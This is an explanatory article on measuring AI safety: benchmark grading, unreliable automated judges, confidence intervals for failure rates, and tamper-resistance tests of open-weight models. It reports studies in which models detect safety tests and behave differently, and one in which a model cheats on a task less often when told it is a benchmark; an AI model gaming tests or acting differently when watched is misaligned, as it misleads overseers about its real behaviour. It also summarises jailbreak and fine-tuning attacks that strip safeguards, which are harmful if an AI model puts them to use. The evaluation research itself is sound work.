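AILuminate's grades depend partly on other models. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse one's rate of bad responses as a reference. A system earns "Very Good" with at most half that rate, "Good" with up to 1.5 times, "Fair" with up to three times and "Poor" beyond that. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, 0.1% bad responses. If the reference rate were 2%, a model with 2.5% would get "Good". If better small models later brought the reference down to 1%, the same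 model would fall to "Fair" without changing. Relative grades suit a buyer comparing products, but they can't show whether a developer has met a fixed promise.

The definitions also need careful reading. In the category for medical, legal, financial and election advice, a response can pass if it includes a disclaimer, and Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to assess accuracy. A reply that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol for a toddler could therefore pass if it also suggests asking a doctor. The hate category covers attacks on people's sensitive personal characteristics but permits demeaning someone for their job or politics. The guard model company's harassment claim covers abuse of a particular person for any reason, so a good grade for hate wouldn't support it. A chatbot that refused every prompt would be graded "Excellent", because AILuminate counts only bad responses.

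MLCommons now publishes results in English and French. It has also drafted a jailbreak version of its benchmark, which uses the same judge to score each model with and without attacks. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. MLCommons warns that the judge's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It planned a full release for early 2026, but its benchmark page still listed the draft in mid-2026.

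### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses to attacks. The researchers sent 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to four open-weight models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to elaborate automated attacks. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged responses as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale from clear refusal to full compliance. The labellers rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful.

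The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. For some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so using several judges doesn't guarantee a better answer.

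People saw only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge would label correctly, so these figures don't necessarily mean that a judge is wrong half the time in an ordinary test. But the hard cases matter a great deal when testers measure attacks. One of the methods, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and testers usually count a success if the judge flags any of them. With that many attempts, even a judge that rarely raises false alarms will probably raise one.

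Errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's responses are truly harmful. The judge catches a fraction *t* of these and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones. On average, the measured rate is then

*measured rate* = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful responses 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses.

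Testers who know *t* and *f* can correct for this by calculating *p* = (*measured rate* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). For the first model, that gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 0.5. To find *t* and *f*, people have to label a sample of each model's responses, including some that the judge classified as harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, for each method of attack.

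### Comparing attack success rates

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may not be comparable. Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat succeeded for 89% of prompts, against 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack generated 392 responses to each prompt, under 49 settings, and picked the one that looked most harmful, while the older method generated only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

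Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeating prompts without a jailbreak. They used Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had complied with 31% of them when asked once. With 50 attempts per prompt at a very high temperature, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge. Much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may therefore come from trying many times.

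Both ways of counting are valid. The chance that one request gets a harmful answer matters to a company worried about ordinary customers, while the chance of at least one success in hundreds of attempts matters if attackers can keep trying, as they can with a downloaded model. Readers need to know which one a paper reports, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave this unclear.

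### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts little about ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied the format and purpose of the prompts independently, the best score fell to 0.622. Several models that had done well dropped to roughly chance, because they had mostly been recognising the format of a benchmark.

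The same researchers gave 35 models 200 HarmBench prompts, varying the introduction to each prompt. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores overstate how safe models will be in use. These averages don't support that very well, since the models were at least as careful when told that the situation was real as when told about a grader. The result also depended on the judge, as one that only looked for keywords found almost no difference between the versions.

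Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied six models acting as agents, which carry out long tasks and may run into a warning or restriction on the way. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its score substantially, and a false purpose shifted it the other way. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes models that suspect their abilities are being tested from models that suspect their safety is being tested, and links both suspicions to more refusals.

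Open-weight models are getting better at detecting safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported research from the lab Neo Research showing that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could detect them.

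Results for the newest closed models may show what comes next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

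Testers can check for this by running the same requests in several versions, some that look like a benchmark and some that look like ordinary use, and reporting the difference. They should include harmless requests as a control, as Nayan and colleagues did, so that they don't mistake faults in the test software for changes in behaviour. For the guard model, the company can use posts exactly as people wrote them, including spelling mistakes and emojis.

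## How many failures prove a flaw

The guard model company promised that its model would catch at least 95% of harassing posts, so it has already disclosed that the model may miss up to 5%. A single missed post therefore doesn't prove a flaw. To prove one, a user has to show that the model misses more than 5% of the posts that the promise covers.

Single failures are also easy to find. If a chat model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests, someone who keeps trying unrelated requests will need an average of 100 tries to get one. The chance of getting 100 safe answers in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 100 tries will produce at least one failure about 63% of the time. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* used similar arithmetic to explain to hackers at DEF CON why the larger bounties required statistical evidence.

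It can be hard to tell whether a real failure was one-off or systematic. McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a language model had invented. Those could be chance errors within the model's known error rate. They could also be systematic, meaning that the model errs more often than its developer said, or errs predictably on a certain kind of request. The harm to the clients is the same either way, but only a systematic failure means that the developer's description of the model is wrong.

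### Margins of error

Suppose the company tests its guard model on a random sample of 400 harassing posts, and the model catches 372, or 93%. That is less than 95%, but a different 400 posts would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

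The best-known formula is *r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of posts. It works well for tests with thousands of items and badly for small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a perfect score gives an interval of zero width, as if 20 correct answers out of 20 proved that a model never errs. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

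(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the true rate is *θ*, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*). Wilson's interval includes every *θ* that is within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed rate. Setting the distance between *θ* and the observed rate equal to 1.96 standard deviations and squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *θ*, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval.

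For 372 out of 400, the interval runs from 90.1% to 95.1%. It includes 95%, so the result doesn't refute the company's claim. If the company tests 1,600 posts and the model catches 1,488, the observed rate is still 93%, but the interval narrows to 91.6% to 94.1%, which refutes the claim. Testing four times as many posts makes the interval about half as wide.

A test can fail to refute the claim without confirming it. With 400 posts, an outsider who wants to prove a flaw needs the whole interval to lie below 95%, which happens if the model catches 371 or fewer. A company that wants to show it has kept its promise needs the whole interval to lie above 95%, which requires at least 389 catches, or 97.25%. Anything from 372 to 388 is inconclusive. These thresholds depend on the confidence level. A 90% interval for 372 out of 400 ends at 94.8%, which would refute the claim, so testers should choose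 the level before they see the result.

Wilson's formula assumes a simple random sample, so it can't be applied directly to the company's earlier test, which combined all the reported posts with a tenth of the others. The guard model caught 30 of the 40 harassing posts in that tenth, which gives an interval from about 60% to 86%. Because each of those 40 posts stands for ten, the overall estimate of 89% could be anywhere from about 83% to 93%, even if the number of unreported harassing posts were known exactly. Reading the other 600 posts barely helps, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 40.

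### When nothing goes wrong

A tester might also send a chat model 300 harmful requests and get no harmful answers. The true rate could still be above zero. To find an upper limit, the tester looks for the highest rate *u* that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. The chance of no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *u*)ⁿ, so

(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small trials of new treatments. It is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

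That may be good enough for a common, mild problem, but it is far from enough for a rare, serious one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result on all 520 puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result 59% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and about 300,000 if the failure rate were one in 100,000.

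Kaur also shows that a single failure can be evidence in a model's favor. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. At the 1% rate, 520 prompts would produce about five failures on average. Exactly one failure is nearly seven times as likely at the 0.5% rate, so it should make the tester more confident that the lower rate is correct. If the choice is instead between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in the same 520 prompts is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, which is weak evidence against the model. The same result can therefore count for or against a model, depending on how many failures the tester had reason to expect.

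### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations assume that every label is correct. If the judge makes mistakes, the same correction as before applies. Statisticians usually write it with the judge's sensitivity (*t*, the share of harmful answers it flags) and specificity (1 − *f*, the share of harmless ones it leaves alone):

*true rate* = (*observed rate* + *specificity* − 1) / (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1).

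If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of a model's answers, the estimated true rate of harmful answers is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. At that rate, about 35 of every 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags about 32 of them, along with about 48 of the 965 harmless ones. Most of the flags are therefore false alarms, and a developer who had promised a rate below 5% would appear to have broken that promise if the raw figure of 8% were used.

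The estimate depends heavily on the specificity when harmful answers are rare. It would be 1.2% if the specificity were 0.93 and 5.7% if it were 0.97. Testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that allows for this. With 1,000 test answers, and error rates estimated from 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%. Treating the error rates as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of roughly 2% to 6%. The paper suggests labelling a small pilot set first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind of answer contributes more to the uncertainty. In this example, most of those labels would go to harmless answers.

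No formula can correct for a very poor judge. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This number is close to zero for a judge that is barely better than guessing, so small errors become enormous. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, estimated it at 0.09 for a judge marking one model's answers to biology questions and at 0.38 for the same judge marking another model's. Using one model's correction for another can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence.

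A judge with low sensitivity is particularly dangerous because its results look reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with AI agents handling transactions. If a judge that catches a fifth of harmful answers flags none of 300 answers, the rule of three limits the flagged rate to 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 5%. Even the 5% limit depends on the judge catching a fifth of harmful answers, which human labels are needed to establish. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

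### Prompts that are nearly the same

Four hundred posts provide less information than they seem to if many of them are alike. Harassment often comes in waves, with dozens of people directing the same insult at the same politician. A model that misses one such post will probably miss most of the others.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 400 posts came in groups of ten with a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the sample would be only as informative as about 210 independent posts. The interval around 93% would widen to roughly 89% to 96%. The larger sample of 1,600 would still refute the claim, but more narrowly, because the upper end of its interval would be about 94.5%. Kaur warns that using the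 reduced number in a formula like Wilson's gives only an approximation.

The effect can be much larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, about three times as large, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. With *ρ* close to 1, a hundred rewordings of one jailbreak would give little more information than a single prompt. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the previous answer has run one trial.

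### Asking the same thing again

Repeating a prompt shows how often the model fails on that prompt, not how often it fails across prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the random choices). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of those changes probably came from the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single try matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time, rising to 98.7% at a temperature of zero.

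Someone who has found a harmful answer should rerun the prompt. If 18 of 20 new runs also produce harmful answers, the prompt reliably bypasses the safeguards. If none do, the original answer may have been a rare accident. The original answer shouldn't count towards the failure rate, because the tester chose the prompt for having already failed.

Running the same prompts more times is a poor substitute for testing more prompts when the claim is about requests in general. In one of Miller's examples, prompts are spread evenly from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Ten answers to each of 40 prompts are then only as informative as one answer to each of 100 prompts. Treating the 400 answers as independent results would make the margin of error far too small.

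Developers don't always specify what they counted when they report test results. In the model card for Claude 2, which Kaur cites, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't say how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

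Repeated runs may miss very rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers prompts that produce an unsafe answer perhaps once in a million tries. Ten runs of such a prompt would almost certainly all be safe, but if a million people each sent it once, there is about a 63% chance that at least one would get an unsafe answer.

### Failures without the attempts

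Failures alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because ten harmful answers could come from 12 prompts or 10,000. Drug safety has the same problem, because patients and doctors report side effects but rarely report their absence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that advises against using voluntary reporting rates to estimate how common a side effect is.

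At DEF CON, the organisers' software recorded every prompt and output, which kept participants from submitting only their failures as if they were typical. McGregor and colleagues still found several submissions whose arguments didn't match the recorded data.

Complete records don't remove every bias. If 500 people test a model that fails 1% of the time and each stops at the first failure, about 90 of them will find one within 20 tries. Each of those 90 could truthfully report a failure rate of at least 5%. Searching through many topics has a similar effect. If the tester uses 95% intervals, a model that exactly meets its promised rate on 40 topics will, on average, appear to fall significantly short on one of them by chance.

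A tester can show that a failure is systematic by finding a pattern first and then testing it on new prompts. A tester who suspects that a certain role-play prompt defeats a model's safeguards could take 50 harmful requests at random from a fixed list, put each into the role-play, and submit all 50 results. If 45 of the answers are harmful, the failure rate for requests in that role-play is somewhere between 79% and 96%. That is strong evidence of a systematic failure, however many other ideas the tester tried first, as long as the tester used none of the 50 requests while searching for the pattern.

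### The given questions and the wider population

A score of 93% on 400 posts is exact only for those posts on that run, but the company's promise covers every harassing post in the population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

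Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is that a model may answer the same question differently next time, and testers can reduce this as much as they want by repeating runs. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the test could have contained other questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who sees one guard model beat another on a fixed list of posts can't assume that it would also do better on next month's posts.

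Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique that estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the language model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The difficulties are called random effects because the method treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population. This lets it estimate generalized accuracy directly. Defence testers use mixed models for a similar reason, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*. They can allow for good and bad days during a trial and still draw conclusions about other days.

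NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, none of which tested safety. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the models averaged about 83% both on reasoning problems about tables of data and on problems about logical fallacies, but on the table problems they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions than on the fallacy problems.

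The same split would help distinguish one-off from systematic failures in a safety test. One guard model might have a random 7% chance of missing each harassing post. Another might catch 93% of the posts every time and always miss the other 7%, all of which use a particular slang word. Both have a catch rate of 93%, but anyone who learns the slang word can get past the second model every time. Telling the two apart takes repeated runs, since a single run of each would look the same.

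The method relies on more assumptions than a simple average, although testers can check some of them. It also can't correct for a test whose questions differ from those people ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were much more like each other than like the queries. This is partly intentional, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. Generalized accuracy on such a benchmark therefore measures accuracy on more prompts of that kind, not on everyday use.

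### When one failure is enough

Some promises allow no failures. If a pharmacy states that its chatbot will never reveal another customer's prescriptions, one genuine leak proves it wrong. Likewise, a single reproduced output can disprove a claim that a model is incapable of something. Kaur notes that failing to obtain the output doesn't prove the claim, because testers are nearly as likely to fail with a model that can produce it very rarely as with one that can't produce it at all.

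For the worst harms, waiting for a reliable estimate of the rate would also be a mistake. A developer might decide that even one working recipe for a nerve agent per million requests is too many. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below that would take 3 million answers, all correctly judged to contain no such recipe. A developer who receives one such recipe can't sensibly ask the reporter for a larger sample.

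How much evidence is enough depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Under Kaur's rule for releasing a model, the developer compares the odds that it is unsafe with the relative harm of releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one. If the release would be 100 times as harmful as the delay, the developer should delay unless the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 in 100. The same rule could apply to flaw reports. Weak evidence of a possible mass-casualty weapon would justify an urgent investigation, but equally weak evidence that a model is sometimes rude would not.

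Even when one failure is enough to prove a flaw, someone has to confirm that the output came from the stated version of the model. An expert also has to check that the output is as dangerous as it looks, since a model can produce a convincing recipe for something that wouldn't work. A very rare failure may be impossible to reproduce from the prompt alone, so the reporter should also save the random seed and settings. Before any reports arrive, the developer should list the outputs it would never accept. The list should be short, because any model would soon violate one that included every insult and factual error.

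## Testing models that anyone can change

The guard model company's promise about South African posts covers only the version it released, at the default setting. A social network that downloads the model may well change it, for example by compressing the weights to run it on cheaper hardware or by training it further on posts that the network's own moderators have labelled. Either change could alter the catch rate, and only testing the changed model would show by how much.

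Developers of chat models also have to consider users who deliberately leave out the guard model or train away the refusals. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that training burdensome.

Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive deliberate or accidental changes to the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish whether an average user might remove the safeguards by accident from whether any attacker could remove them on purpose. Safeguards that survive ordinary use may still fail against a determined attacker.

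### A stated budget of changes

The claim that a model resists tampering is too vague to test, because the result depends on how hard someone tries. Safe-makers have the same problem. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can see what the rating covers, though it excludes explosives and longer attacks.

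A tamper test should evaluate a model under a stated budget of changes. The budget specifies which kinds of change are allowed, how much training is allowed and on what data, how many attempts the tester may make, and how much of its usefulness the model may lose. Researchers usually measure training in steps. In each step, a program runs a small batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts its weights.

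The guard model company could promise that its model will still flag at least 93% of harassing posts after a network compresses the weights to 8 bits each and trains the model on up to 10,000 of the network's own posts. The promise would have to exclude training on badly labelled posts, which could ruin any model. To test the promise, the company would make several changed versions, each trained on different posts, and repeat its original test on each. The promise should apply to each version separately, because a network will use only one of them.

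Compression can matter even when nobody intends to change the model's behaviour. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, tested a compressed 8-bit version of a Chinese open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It chose that version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to its own users. To check that compression hadn't done much damage, CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on science and mathematics benchmarks. This was a sensible check of the model's abilities, but it can't show whether compression affected refusals.

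### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist misuse or tampering. Two kinds of tampering used harmless training data, as a business adapting a model might, and six used harmful data. The ninth altered the model's internal calculations as it ran, without changing its weights.

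An attack may fail with one set of training settings and succeed with another, so a test with only one set can make a model look safer than it is. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched automatically for the most damaging settings, with 40 tries for each pair of model and attack.

The researchers measured both safety and usefulness. The judge StrongREJECT scored each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. The researchers measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They then reported the highest harm score among the settings that reduced the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. For example, a model that started at 59% had to score at least about 53%. Without this limit, the search could select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be much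 help. When the researchers removed the limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Every model had a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines further training with jailbreak prompts, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary training on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84 for the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning. Larger models didn't seem safer. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 under an attack that gave the 8B version a score of 0.83.

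Harmless training also weakened safeguards. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 across the two harmless kinds of training. That figure comes from the most damaging settings the search found, so a typical business would probably weaken the safeguards less. But a business that picks its settings only for performance on its own task could choose the damaging ones without noticing.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One of the five versions already trained by others used a defence called TAR, which simulates attacks during training. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong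 answers.

Some defences did much better against a weaker attack. The researchers limited one attack to at most 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR in this experiment got the score below 0.82. A developer could therefore reasonably offer Booster to businesses worried about a few bad examples in their training data, but shouldn't claim that it stops attackers.

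The exact scores may be inaccurate, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that StrongREJECT often flags harmless responses. Picking the highest of 40 scores also favours settings on which the judge happened to overstate the harm. Hossain and colleagues found moderate positive correlations, from 0.54 to 0.71, between StrongREJECT's scores and those of three other safety benchmarks. These problems make small differences between models hard to interpret, but they are much less likely to explain why all 21 models failed.

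### Measuring how long safeguards last

TamperBench records how bad a model can get, but not how much training it takes to get there. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, test the model repeatedly while an attack is under way. Their attacks try to restore hazardous biology knowledge, so they measure safety as the share of wrong answers on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They measure capability as average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) combines the two:

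TRI = ∫₀ᵀ *Safety*(*t*) × *Capability*(*t*) d*t*,

where *t* is the number of training steps so far and *T* is the total. In other words, it is the area under the curve of safety times capability. Dahlgren and Muhamed trained each model for 500 steps and estimated the area from tests every 100 steps.

Suppose a 500-step attack lowers the safety of two models from 0.7 to 0.3 while their capability stays at 0.6. Model A's safety stays at 0.7 until step 400, while model B's drops to 0.3 by step 100. Testing only before and after the attack would make them look equally resistant. The product of safety and capability is 0.42 before the drop and 0.18 after it, and averages 0.30 during the 100 steps in which safety falls. The integral is 400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.30 = 198 for model A and 100 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.18 = 102 for model B. Dividing by 500 steps gives about 0.40 and 0.20. The published scores appear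 to include this division, since they are all below 1.

Multiplying safety by capability keeps a broken model from scoring well. Over the whole attack, the TAR version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. It came last of 11 models, with a TRI that the paper gives as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. The two scores have to be multiplied at each step, before averaging. A model that was perfectly safe but useless for half the attack, and fully capable but unsafe for the other half, would average 0.5 on both, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25. Its TRI would be zero because it was never safe and useful at the same time.

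Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest TRI, at 0.358. The best defended version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321, which Dahlgren and Muhamed compare with 0.316 for an undefended model. That difference doesn't mean much, because each benchmark had only 100 questions and the undefended model was a later version, Llama 3.1.

The TRI also has drawbacks as a measure of danger. A model with more general knowledge gets a higher score than an equally resistant model with less. Most of model A's score comes from the first 400 steps, but an attacker can continue to step 500. The TRI is useful for comparing ways of training a model, but a developer deciding whether to release one also needs to know how dangerous it can become.

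### How developers overstate durability

TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of hostile training. Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks five times each with the developers' own code, changing only the random seed. Before the attacks, the defended model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing among four options. The developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the other raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

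The developers probably reported their results accurately, since their figures fell within the range of the reruns. But an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result. The original code for another defence, RepNoise, turned off random shuffling of the training data, so repeating the test would always have given the same reassuring result.

Averages can be just as misleading, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. The highest score therefore matters more than the mean, but the main results for TAR gave the mean over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same approach.

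A test may also miss knowledge that a model still has. An early version of TAR scored no better than guessing when Qi and colleagues used the standard question format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. They also restored much of a later version's hazardous knowledge by training it on biology text chosen to exclude that knowledge. With RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. The developers described these defences as removing or unlearning the knowledge, but the defences had only made it harder to reach. Some defences also fail against changes that require no training.

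According to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. Qi and colleagues still see some value in the defences, since even a weak one may prevent accidents or make an attack harder. They recommend that developers state exactly which changes a defence should withstand and then search thoroughly for failures within those limits.

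### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering weapons-related biology out of the training data. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and flagged any document with two or more. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The strictest filter deleted everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version used a small language model to review flagged documents in the final part of training and keep the ones that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

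The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one, both with and without circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, so the researchers created a version that would measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

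The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. That is more than ten times as much training as earlier defences applied after the main training could resist. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which is one of those defences, but it didn't give the filtered models any hazardous knowledge. Filtering could therefore help when users weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as well as when they try to remove them.

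Filtering doesn't help much when users supply the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about a hazardous biology paper if its abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the models withstood a combination of further training and supplied text. Filtering also seems to work poorly against toxic language, perhaps because a model can produce it without knowing rare facts.

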